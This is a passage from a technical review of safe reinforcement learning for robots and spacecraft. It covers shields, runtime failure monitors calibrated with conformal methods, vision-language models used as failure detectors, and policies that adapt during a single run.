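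Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield while the machine is running, and only for decisions it is about to face. In a two-player version of the game Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Computing a shield in advance for a similar problem, looking ten steps ahead, had taken about six hours. But the computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps and has no guaranteed limit, so this method suits machines that can safely wait for an answer.

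A short horizon also misses dangers that develop slowly. If the rover is 20 moves from its charger with 18 units of battery left, it cannot reach the charger, but a shield that checks only 17 moves ahead detects no violation. Engineers should therefore compute the battery rule in advance and use the short-horizon calculation for hazards such as other vehicles.

Some methods learn to estimate risk instead of requiring a complete model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated navigation, this made training considerably safer than checking one step at a time. Like learned safety filters, these methods give a weaker guarantee than methods that use a complete model. *ProSh* (2025), which also learns its risk estimates, states that its formal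 guarantee depends on their accuracy.

A model small enough to compute a shield from may still omit an important hazard. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game, which the shield wins automatically if the environment does something the model excludes. After that, the shield is no longer guaranteed to protect the machine.

Engineers can respond by giving the opponent more options, as in the table of battery use, and by checking the model while a mistake would do little harm. The rover could start by driving one position out and back. If the trip uses three units of battery instead of two, the rover detects the slope while it is next to its charger. It then needs a shield computed for the higher battery use, which engineers can store on board before the run. This test helps only if the ground near the charger resembles the ground further out.

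### Policies that rely on their shield

A policy trained with a shield never encounters the consequences of the actions the shield blocks, so it may not learn to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues measured this in Snake with a policy whose rewards encouraged risky attacks on the other snake. In some training runs, they also penalized the policy for each action the shield blocked. The table gives the policy's wins in 1,000 games after training.

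| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

Penalties made the policy less dependent on the shield, but not independent of it. Alshiekh and colleagues had already concluded that the shield must stay on after training. That works unless a sensor fault or a crashed processor disables the shield, which leaves the machine relying on a policy that never learned to operate safely without it.

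With the shield on, the four policies differ by less than 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A team that trains in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, can therefore train without the shield and add it for the real run. In this experiment, the policy trained without the shield came close to the best result when the shield was on and was clearly the best when it was off.

Training on real hardware may need the shield from the start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a gradually falling probability, so that the policy begins to experience the penalties for unsafe actions. The team can do this only where it can tolerate some violations. It could also move the policy to a simulator for that stage and measure how often the machine fails there with the shield off.

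## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and coming failures

Shields, filters and backup controllers protect a machine only from dangers that their models include, so engineers add monitors to detect during the run when conditions have become unfamiliar or a failure is near. A monitor can check whether the current input is unlike the training data, whether the policy is behaving inconsistently, and whether the fallback can still save the machine. These checks often give different results. For example, a drone may fly well over terrain it has never seen, or fly smoothly towards a power line that its camera cannot pick out.

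### Unfamiliar inputs

One way to measure novelty is random network distillation, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, apply to robot arms. They start with a network g whose weights are random and never change, so its outputs are meaningless but repeatable. They then train a second network, f, to reproduce those outputs on observations from successful runs. On a familiar observation o, the two networks nearly agree. On an unfamiliar one, f has had no practice, and the gap tends to be larger. The novelty score is the size of the gap:

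s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖.

Both networks take the policy's internal encoding of the camera image as input instead of raw pixels, which makes the score less sensitive to changes the policy ignores. The monitor adds up the scores from the most recent steps and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

A novel input doesn't always lead to failure. In one simulated task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into place, and some of the test blocks had unfamiliar proportions. In the failed runs that a novelty monitor detected, the alarm came after only 2% of the time allowed, when the robot had done almost nothing. The monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged) was 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was probably reacting to the unfamiliar blocks, some of which the policy could handle.

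### Inconsistent commands

Many robot policies plan several commands at a time, carry out the first few and then plan again. Agia describes a monitor called STAC that compares successive plans where they overlap. In the block-pushing task, each plan covers 16 steps and the robot carries out eight, so the second half of one plan covers the same moments as the first half of the next. These halves should agree as long as the scene develops normally.

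STAC draws 256 plans each time the policy plans and measures the distance between that set and the previous one. Comparing single plans would cause false alarms, because a policy may have two good ways round an obstacle and choose between them at random. The distance between sets is close to zero if half the plans go left and half go right both times, but large if most go left the first time and most go right the second. STAC adds up these distances from the start of the run, so both persistent jitter and a single big change of direction raise the total.

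### Whether the fallback can still work

Neither of these scores shows whether there is still time to act. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, estimate this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Its fallback is a balancing policy that tries to bring the robot to an upright standstill. Let g(x) measure how far the state x is from that goal, with negative values once the robot has reached it. The monitor is a network that estimates

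V(x) = E[the smallest g the robot reaches in the next 3 seconds under the fallback],

where the average covers random variations in friction, body mass and sensor noise. V is a learned, probabilistic counterpart of the recoverable set. A second estimate, σ, measures how unfamiliar the state is, again by random network distillation. The robot switches to the balancing policy if V rises above −0.2 or σ rises above 0.2, so the monitor treats a state that it cannot judge as one that the fallback may not survive.

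### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Engineers often have no recordings of failures from which to choose a threshold, because producing them could wreck the machine. Conformal calibration needs only successful runs. Suppose that nine test runs succeeded, and that the highest novelty score in each, in ascending order, was

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 5.8.

The engineers then take three steps:

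1. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate per run, δ. Here it is 20%.
2. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where n is the number of runs and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Set the threshold at the kth smallest score, 4.2.

The highest score of a tenth successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds 4.2 only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. The argument works for any score, good or bad, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes (*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

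The example uses one number per run because each moment in a run resembles the one before, so moments within a run are not exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also reduces each run of a two-armed robot to one number, the highest score after smoothing over 50 samples. Scores may also follow a regular pattern during a normal run, so *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates a threshold that varies over time.

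Guaranteeing a lower false-alarm rate δ takes more runs. With nine runs, the lowest δ the method can guarantee is 10%, with the threshold at the highest score. Guaranteeing 5% takes at least 19 runs, and 1% takes at least 99. Agia calibrated STAC for 5% on a real robot with only ten successful runs, which can guarantee about 9% at best.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. If the intended false-alarm rate is 20%, a threshold based on nine runs has about a one-in-five chance of producing a true rate above 30%. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia points out that guaranteeing failure detection would require data from failed runs.

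### When the real run differs from the calibration runs

Conformal calibration assumes that the machine will meet the same conditions as in the calibration runs, so its guarantee does not cover unfamiliar conditions, where the monitor is most needed. Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that this assumption, known as exchangeability, is difficult to verify and often fails in practice.

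A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows how the guarantee weakens when conditions change. Applied to a monitor, the theorem raises the limit on false alarms from δ to δ + ρ. Here ρ is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If ρ is 0.3, a limit of 5% becomes 35%. If the old and new conditions have nothing in common, ρ is 1 and the limit is meaningless. Engineers usually can't measure ρ before sending a machine somewhere new.

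The machine can also change while its surroundings stay the same. Hardware wears and sensors drift. Changing the controller can also alter the distribution of the monitor's scores, so the monitor needs to be recalibrated when the policy is retrained. Agia found that even calibrating on the human demonstrations used to train the policy, instead of on the policy's own successful runs, led to many more false alarms.

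Statistical tests for distribution shift don't show whether the calibration is still usable. In a COVID-19 case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that two such tests detected a shift in every task but couldn't distinguish catastrophic shifts from harmless ones.

Engineers can widen the calibration data by deliberately disturbing the test runs. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, did this for robot policies that follow written instructions, adding clutter and distracting objects and rewording the instructions. They used the disturbed runs both to train a failure detector and to set its threshold. They report results as F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real arm running a policy called π0, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that labelling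 every run a failure would have scored, since more than half of the runs failed. With a second policy, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for labelling every run a failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may do worse under disturbances it hasn't covered.

Adaptive Conformal Filtering instead adjusts its threshold during the run, but it needs many steps before its guarantee means much.

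### How many alarms are real

A monitor that seems accurate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks ten windows of data per second, and one window in a thousand is dangerous. It raises an alarm in 95% of the dangerous windows and 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 windows, the 100 dangerous ones produce 95 alarms and the 99,900 safe ones produce 999, so only about 9% of the alarms are real. In an hour, the monitor checks 36,000 windows and raises about 360 false alarms.

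Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about 90% of the alarms real.

The switch to a backup controller can wait for repeated alarms, and waiting before acting helps here too. The table shows the effect of two such persistence rules, assuming that errors in different checks are independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Danger detected within five checks | Minimum added delay |
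|---|---|---|---|
| Act on any alarm | 360 an hour | Almost 100% | None |
| Three alarms in a row | One in 28 hours | 94% | 0.2 s |
| Three alarms in the last five checks | One in about 5 hours | 99.9% | 0.2 s |

In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters. If each one has an even chance of being followed by another, about 90 checks an hour still meet the three-in-a-row rule. Engineers should therefore measure how long false alarms last in test runs before relying on the rule.

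Römer and colleagues found that checking the novelty score at single steps raised false alarms in most successful runs. Adding scores over a window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. They also combined the novelty score with a measure of how widely the policy's possible commands are scattered. With constant thresholds, requiring both signals detected 59% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. Accepting either signal detected 93% of failures and warned much earlier, but raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs.

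Each signal was calibrated for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, so the combined rate for two signals should have stayed below 20%. The measured rate was higher, and altered objects and positions in the test runs probably explain much of the difference. The calibration also reused the novelty network's training runs, which violates the proof's assumptions.

The best overall result came from requiring both signals, with a looser threshold that varied over time. This detected 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs, so a machine that gets only one run could have about a one-in-three chance of abandoning a mission that would have succeeded. This type of threshold also has no guarantee for a whole run.

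### A layered monitor for robot arms

Agia's full monitor, Sentinel, combines STAC with a vision-language model (an AI model that can answer questions about images and video), and either one can raise an alarm. STAC checks every new plan. The vision-language model uses the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit to judge whether the robot is still on course to finish.

In one simulated test, two robot arms had to close the lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% of those with boxes of unfamiliar proportions. Agia compared Sentinel and its parts with several other monitors, and the table combines the results for both kinds of box.

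| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to images from earlier runs | 100% | 32% |
| Variance of the policy's plans | 26% | 4% |
| The policy's error on its own training task | 100% | 9% |
| STAC | 99% | 6% |
| GPT-4o with a single image | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o with video | 77% | 9% |
| Sentinel (STAC and GPT-4o with video) | 100% | 13% |

Image similarity raised an alarm in every successful run with an unfamiliar box. STAC usually raised no alarm in those runs because the policy's plans stayed consistent. Detecting failures from the policy's error on its training objective worked almost as well as STAC here but did worse on the block-pushing task, where there are many valid ways to move.

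STAC's accuracy also depends on how many steps of each plan the robot carries out before making a new one. When the block-pushing robot carried out two steps instead of eight, detection fell from 95% to 61%, because successive plans differed so little that even a failing policy appeared consistent.

The real-world test used a mobile robot that pushed a chair under a table, with ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC detected eight of the failures and GPT-4o detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. Because the test included only ten failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

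STAC did less well when Römer and colleagues tested it against their own method. Its balanced accuracy averaged 68% over five tasks, compared with 78% for theirs. On a block-sorting task it was 48%, no better than guessing. They attribute much of STAC's success elsewhere to run length. Failed runs tend to last longer, so its accumulating score eventually crosses the threshold, but often too late to help.

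### Confident failures

STAC can miss failures when a policy is consistently wrong. In another of Agia's simulations, the arms had to cover an object with a cloth, and the policy tended to let go of the cloth before it reached the object. The movements were smooth and the plans agreed with one another, so STAC detected only 12% of the failures.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where a system approves an action that is wrong in the true state of the world, or that its evidence doesn't justify, and keeps operating as if all were well. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot has an outdated map that doesn't show a pallet blocking the aisle. The robot confidently plans a route through the pallet, and its low-level controller accepts the command because it uses the same map.

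All three kinds of monitor can miss such a failure. If a camera freezes on an image of an empty road, the input looks familiar, the policy's plans agree, and a recoverability check based on that image finds plenty of room to stop. Making the policy's confidence score more sensitive won't help. The monitor needs independent evidence, such as a comparison of how far the wheels have turned with how much the image has changed. To catch slow failures, it can check progress towards the goal.

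Vision-language models can judge this progress because they can recognise that a cloth is lying beside an object instead of on it. In the covering task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 79% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Asking it in three different ways and taking the majority answer cut false alarms to 7%. With STAC added, the monitor detected 88% of failures, with false alarms in 11% of successful runs.

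The same models performed inconsistently across scenes. GPT-4o worked reasonably well on the box but raised false alarms in 95% of successful covering runs because it misread the videos. Engineers therefore have to test a vision-language model on the actual machine and task, and again if they replace the model. Agia used models that were current in 2024 and expects newer ones to do better.

Slow replies also limit the use of vision-language models. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, during which a car at 15 m/s would travel 210 metres and a rover at 5 cm/s would move 70 centimetres. A vision-language model therefore suits slow tasks, or decisions that can wait, such as whether to begin the next phase. Agia also ran the models over an internet connection. A machine that may lose contact needs a smaller model that fits on its own computer, and engineers have to measure that model's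 accuracy and speed.

### Predicting a fall and preventing it

To train the humanoid monitor, Feng and colleagues needed data from states where a robot may or may not regain its balance. They trained a second policy to push and unbalance a simulated walking robot until it reached states whose outcome the monitor could not yet predict, while avoiding states where a fall was already certain. They then simulated the balancing policy from the states the robot reached and added the results to the training data. Random starting poses were unsuitable because a foot that starts inside the floor makes the simulation results meaningless.

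After 30 rounds, which took about six hours, the monitor recognised 89% of the recoverable states in tests on robots that had just been pushed hard, up from 67% at the start. It was right about 94% of the states it classified as recoverable.

They then let the monitor trigger the fallback in simulated walks, running 4,096 trials for each push setting. They tested a healthy walking policy and one they had degraded with sensor noise and blackouts.

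| Policy and longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy, 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded, no push | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded, 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The rate of false alarms depended heavily on how the monitor was trained. It learned from both short stretches of movement and complete three-second simulations of the fallback. A version trained only on short stretches interrupted normal walking. An earlier method that ignored the time limit raised alarms in more than 86% of harmless states.

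With the healthy policy, the monitor predicted every fall. But under the longest pushes it prevented only about a quarter of falls, because the balancing policy could not always recover. About two in five alarms interrupted a robot that would have stayed up anyway. Such an interruption does little harm if the robot can resume walking, but it could ruin a task that has to finish on time.

The thresholds have no conformal guarantee, and Feng and colleagues describe their monitor as uncalibrated. They demonstrated it on a real robot but reported no fall rates from hardware. A simulator can produce thousands of falls safely, so engineers could use simulated falls to calibrate the share of falls that the monitor misses. Successful runs alone are not enough for this calibration. The result would still depend on the sim-to-real gap.

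### An alarm that no human receives

On a supervised machine, even a vague alarm is useful because a person can look and decide what to do. Without a person, an alarm helps only if it triggers a fallback that can still work. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, s the probability that the fallback then prevents the failure, L the harm from a failure and c the cost of an unnecessary switch. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile if

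p × s × L > (1 − p) × c.

If 9% of alarms are real and the fallback works half the time, switching to it at every alarm is worthwhile only if an unnecessary switch does less than about a twentieth of the harm of a failure. This is probably true for a drone that can hover for a few seconds and then continue, but it may not be if the fallback ends the mission. If the fallback never works (s = 0), acting on the alarm can only do harm.

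The alarm also has to come while the machine is still in the recoverable set, even with delays from smoothing and computation. Under the longest pushes, the humanoid's monitor predicted a fall with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That is usually too late to regain balance, but a different fallback could use the time to soften the impact.

A short correction is sometimes enough to rescue a failing run. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate whether a robot arm was still making progress. The monitor averages its last three estimates and raises no alarm for about the first three seconds, when even good runs show no progress. After an alarm, a planner uses a learned model to search for a few commands that would return the arm to a state from which the policy can finish. Each search takes 108 milliseconds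 on the real arm.

This raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5% over ten simulated tasks and from 40% to 60% on the real arm. In the simulations, the monitor had trained on 200 runs of each task with the same range of disturbances as the tests, so the results don't show how well it would work in unfamiliar conditions. A wrong correction can also spoil a run that would have succeeded.

Engineers can set a different threshold for each response. A drone might slow down at the first weak alarm, which has little downside and gives slower checks time to finish, but turn back only after a strong and persistent one. Engineers also need to vary the response with the phase of the task. In the last metres of a landing, for example, an alarm about unfamiliar ground should not make the drone stop or turn back.

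## Letting the policy adapt during its only run

A fallback can keep a machine safe but leave its task unfinished. A satellite that drifts harmlessly after a thruster fault still has to point its antenna at Earth eventually, and nobody can go up to repair it. The policy might manage to point the antenna if it could adapt, which means changing, during the run, how it turns observations into commands.

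A policy that adapts during its run may learn to cope with new conditions in which a frozen policy may repeat the same mistake until the run ends. But engineers can prove properties of a frozen policy and test it in advance, while an adapting policy is no longer the one they checked after its first change. Rushby gives two reasons in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* why adaptation conflicts with aviation-style certification. Engineers can't verify stability against a model that the machine learns only in operation, and the controller isn't a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm.

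Developers can still test an adapting policy if they treat the starting policy and its update rule as one system and restart learning from the same point in every trial. As with a frozen policy, 300 trials without a failure then show, with 95% confidence, that the system's failure rate is below about 1%. Adaptation complicates proofs more than testing, because weights that can change become part of the state. A network with 10,000 such weights adds 10,000 variables to a reachability analysis.

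### Learning within a single life

In single-life reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues give the policy data from a source environment, then run the policy in a target environment with different dynamics or starting positions. The task and the reward stay the same. The policy may receive a reward only when it completes the task, so it can get stuck for a long time with no reward to guide it.

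The obvious approach is fine-tuning, which continues the reinforcement learning that produced the policy. Many such algorithms train a value function Q(s, a), a network that estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, and adjust the policy towards actions with high values. These estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, and the policy moves towards states whose value is overestimated. During ordinary training, a reset soon returns the machine to familiar states. Chen and colleagues found that, in a single run without resets, fine-tuned policies could drift among unfamiliar states without returning to familiar ones.

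*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) studied the same algorithm that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned. Without resets of the robot's position, the policy explored poorly, and learning became much slower or failed. Making the commands more random whenever performance stalled or fell recovered the lost performance, including on a real robot. This remedy is hard to recommend for a drone over a lake, because more random commands could make it crash.

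Chen and colleagues' own method, Q-weighted adversarial learning (QWALE), rewards the machine for reaching states that resemble the best ones in its earlier data. It repeats four steps during the run:

1. Train a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability q(s) that a state comes from the earlier data and not from the current run.
2. In this training, weight each earlier state by exp(Q(s, a) − b), where b is the value of the machine's current state. A frozen copy of the original value function supplies these values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
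3. Add a bonus to the task reward: r′(s) = r(s) − log(1 − q(s)).
4. Update the policy and its value function with the old and new data.

Suppose the current state has a value of 0.5. An earlier state with a value of 0.9 gets a weight of about 1.5, and one with a value of 0.3 gets about 0.8, so the discriminator favours states closer to success. A state with q = 0.9 then gets a bonus of 2.3, while one with q = 0.1 gets 0.1. These bonuses guide a machine in an unfamiliar state back to familiar states first, and then through them towards the goal.

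The table shows how many of ten simulated runs finished within 200,000 steps.

| What was new | QWALE | Fine-tuning | Learning from scratch | Frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mug started in a new place on a table | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Wind pushed a moving point off course | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Hurdles stood in the way of a running robot | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| A robot arm had to close two doors after practising each separately | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

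The frozen policy finished only 5 of 40 runs, which is the reason to let it adapt. In the wind, earlier training hurt, since the fine-tuned policy finished one run while a policy that started with no training finished eight.

QWALE needed an average of 44,000 to 80,000 steps, counting unfinished runs as 200,000 steps. At ten commands per second, that is 74 minutes to more than two hours of trial and error. Chen and colleagues could allow this because they assumed that the machine can recover from any mistake, and they even modified the running robot so that it could get up after flipping over. If each step instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing irreversible damage, a machine would have only about a 1% chance of surviving 44,000 steps.

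### Later attempts on real robots

Choosing among existing behaviours takes less trial and error than learning a new one. In *Adapt On-the-Go*, Chen, Chada and colleagues (2023) gave a four-legged Go1 robot a set of pre-trained behaviours and had it select and adapt whichever had the highest estimated value in its current situation. Within one episode and without supervision, the robot adapted more than twice as efficiently as earlier methods and moved forward with roller skates on its feet.

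*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft robot that learned a task in a single run, with no earlier data and no simulator. The robot, a platform on six flexible actuators, took as little as 15 minutes to learn to balance a sliding puck by tilting. It also learned the task after the researchers cut through half of the actuators, and then performed about as well as the intact platform.

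Walls around the platform kept the puck from falling off, so no command could end the experiment. The puck could still get stuck in a corner, where the robot learned almost nothing. The researchers avoided this by setting targets near the centre at first and spreading them over the whole platform during the first half of training. Without this schedule, the robot could not reliably learn to balance the puck at arbitrary points. Most of the safety comes from the walls and the schedule, which the engineers chose beforehand, and very little comes from the learning algorithm.

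For large pre-trained robot policies, the gains within one run are still small. In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to estimate task progress, pₜ, from camera images and the instruction. The reward at each step is pₜ − pₜ₋₁, so the policy gets feedback before the task ends. In simulated tasks, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from 36.4% to 39.8% with changed positions, from 39.8% to 41.9% with changed appearances, and from 38.6% to 41.5% with new objects and instructions.

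These results came from updating the policy every eight steps. When updated at every step, OpenVLA did slightly worse than the frozen policy on all three tasks used to compare update intervals. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a team with one run can't try several intervals and keep the best. The policy will also adapt towards the wrong goal if the progress model gives wrong estimates in an unfamiliar scene.

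*VLRLA* (2026) keeps the weights fixed and gives the policy a growing record of its actions and rewards. This improved success in simulation and on real robots, including on unseen tasks. Part of the benefit seems to come from feedback carried over from earlier episodes, which a machine on its only run doesn't have.

### Staying where mistakes can be undone

If some mistakes are permanent, the machine needs an estimate of whether it can get back before it tries something new. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies, one that does the task and one that returns the machine to its starting state. The reset policy's value function estimates how likely a return is to succeed. If the estimate for the next action is too low, the reset policy takes over.

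The estimate can be wrong, so the abort rule has to allow for uncertainty. One way is to train several value functions and use the lowest estimate. Suppose the estimates of a rover's chance of driving back out of a crater are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the rover enters only if the chance is at least 0.6. It would enter if it used the average, 0.67, but it stays out because it uses the lowest.

In their experiments, this greatly reduced the number of manual resets and of actions that led to irreversible states, but did not eliminate them. A network learns which states are irreversible partly from attempts that reached them, and a machine with only one run has to make those attempts in a simulator. Learning when to turn back is also hard. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested simulated robots that had to choose when to reset, with a penalty for each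 reset. On the humanoid, every algorithm did considerably worse than with resets at fixed conditions.

Safe exploration, which restricts learning to actions that the machine can survive, can also use an explicit model with a range for each unknown. Suppose a rover can climb out of a sandy hollow only if its wheels' grip exceeds the slope's steepness (rise divided by run). If its grip is between 0.3 and 0.6, it may enter slopes of up to 0.3, or about 17 degrees. If driving on a gentler slope narrows the range to 0.4–0.6, it may try slopes of up to 0.4, or about 22 degrees. The rover never needs to enter a hollow to find out whether it can leave, but this reasoning fails if the sand further on is looser.

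Without such prior knowledge, a learner can find out that an action is fatal only by trying it or by asking. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent can earn nearly as much reward as the best policy, even when mistakes are permanent and there are no resets, if it can consult a mentor. The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent needs help less and less often. If it grew with the square root, for example, a million steps would need about a thousand questions. A Mars rover could ask some of them and wait for the answers, but a lander in its final descent wouldn't have time to ask any.

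### Adapting only a few parameters

Engineers can keep more of their proof valid by deciding in advance what may change. They fix the policy's structure and let the machine estimate only a few physical quantities, such as its mass or the strength of each thruster, within stated ranges.

*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) does this for systems whose equations are linear in the unknown quantities. It also calculates an upper limit on the time the machine needs to return to the safe set. In a simulated example, the adaptive controller returned in 0.53 seconds, within the limit of 2.32 seconds, and stayed in the safe set. A simpler controller with no margin for estimation error entered the safe set after 0.71 seconds but then left it, and was far outside after five seconds.

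Rushby thinks this approach is limited for damaged aircraft because useful assumptions about the damage are almost impossible to write down, even though certification within stated assumptions is a standard problem. If engineers assume that part of one control surface is lost, the piece may still have come off cleanly or be flapping. A weaker thruster is much easier to describe with one number.

The machine also has to move to learn. Suppose a satellite's true angular acceleration is b times the commanded one, where b is 1 for a healthy thruster and −1 for one that pushes the wrong way. Each acceleration measurement has an error of about 0.01 degrees per second squared. With commands of 0.1 in the same units, the satellite can estimate b to within about 0.02 from 25 measurements. With commands of 0.01 it needs 2,500 measurements, and with no commands it cannot estimate b at all.

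Control engineers call a sufficiently varied sequence of commands persistent excitation. *Physics-based Online Adaptive Koopman Model Predictive Attitude Control for Combined Spacecraft* (2026) deals with a spacecraft attached to a target whose properties are not known exactly. It notes that the variation comes mainly from transients, when the spacecraft is still correcting its orientation. As the spacecraft settles, the controller gradually reduces its learned correction to the original model, which helps keep the estimates from drifting when there is little to learn from. A satellite that has been pointing steadily for months may therefore have a poor estimate of how a thruster will behave when it next needs it.

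### Quadrotors that adapt in flight

A recurrent network can adapt while its weights stay fixed, because its memory carries information from one step to the next. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained separate controllers for 1,000 simulated quadrotors and then trained one network with only 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. It flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and adapted to each within milliseconds. The researchers also tested it in wind, with different propellers, and while someone poked the aircraft.

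Engineers can test this exact network before the flight because only its memory changes. A proof would be harder because it would have to include the memory in the state, but it would not have to treat every weight as a variable.

*Learning on the Fly* (2025) goes further and retrains the policy itself during flight, using a simulator that it corrects with data from the real aircraft. A small quadrotor learned to compensate for a diagonal wind in two or three updates. A larger one, which differed greatly from the simulated model, followed its figure-of-eight course badly at first but improved within a few updates. Flying badly at first is harmless in an open test area but might cause a crash near a cliff.

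### When the safeguard removes the controller that could recover

Runtime assurance doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it can also protect a machine whose policy adapts. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) calculates how much disturbance the backup, which it calls the recovery mode, can withstand if the switch happens inside a region called the recovery tube. Inside the tube, the recovery mode shrinks the machine's error, its distance from a reference path, at a rate γ, while disturbances push it outwards at up to d. For a tube of radius r, the guarantee holds if

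d ≤ γr.

With γ = 2 per second and r = 0.5 metres, the recovery mode can withstand disturbances of up to 1 metre per second. A disturbance of d = 0.6 metres per second would leave a lasting error of at most d/γ, or 0.3 metres.

A fault can also weaken the recovery mode, and then the safeguard and the adapting policy interfere with each other. Suppose one of the satellite's thrusters begins to push in the wrong direction. The policy's first correction makes the satellite spin faster, which the policy can use to identify the fault. But to a monitor that measures only the spin, the policy appears to be making things worse. If the monitor has a latching switch, it permanently removes the policy just as the policy is about to recover.

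Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, encountered this problem in a detailed spacecraft simulation. The controller uses Rapid Motor Adaptation, in which a network estimates a compact description of the fault from recent commands and the resulting motion, and the policy uses this description to choose its next command. For faults within the range used in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of those that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that ignored the fault recovered from none, and the best classical adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the changes in strength. But a shield that latched into a safe mode could still suppress the learned controller.

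Shojaei's remedy is a recovery-deadline certificate. Because the controller is adapting, the shield gives it a limited time to recover before stepping in. Conformal calibration sets the limit, here using recovery times instead of a monitor's scores. Suppose engineers simulate faults until they have 99 successful recoveries and accept a 5% chance of interrupting a controller that would have recovered. The deadline is then the 95th shortest recovery time, say 40 seconds. If the next fault comes from the same distribution and the controller can recover from it, the controller has at least a 95% chance of doing so within the deadline.

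With the certificate, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases where the controller failed to recover. These figures come from simulation and depend on which faults the simulator generated. Outside the training range, a retrained version of the controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time. Training on four times as much data from that range lowered the recovery rate, so a team should use its simulation time to cover a wider variety of faults.

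This kind of calibration limits unnecessary interruptions, but engineers have to check separately that the machine can survive until the deadline. If the satellite's safe mode can stop a spin of up to 5 degrees per second, and the wrong corrections add 0.05 degrees per second to the spin every second, the satellite can wait 100 seconds, well beyond a 40-second deadline. If a stronger thruster adds 0.2 degrees per second every second, the satellite can wait only 25 seconds, so the shield has to step in before some good recoveries are complete. Gentler commands would allow a longer wait but also make the fault slower to identify. For any of these waits to be safe, the safe mode must also work without the faulty thruster.

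The statistical guarantee doesn't hold for an unfamiliar fault, but the consequences may be tolerable. If recovery takes longer than the deadline, the satellite enters safe mode, as it would have done earlier with a latching switch. Permanent damage before the deadline would be more serious, so the shield also needs a hard limit on spin that applies however promising the recovery looks.

### Choosing what may change

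Freezing the policy is the better choice when its tests cover the expected conditions, or when the machine has no time to recover from a bad first guess, as in the last metres of a landing. A lander can still adapt earlier by estimating its engine's thrust from small burns during the cruise, then freezing the estimate before the descent. Engineers can test the policy in advance across the whole range of possible estimates.

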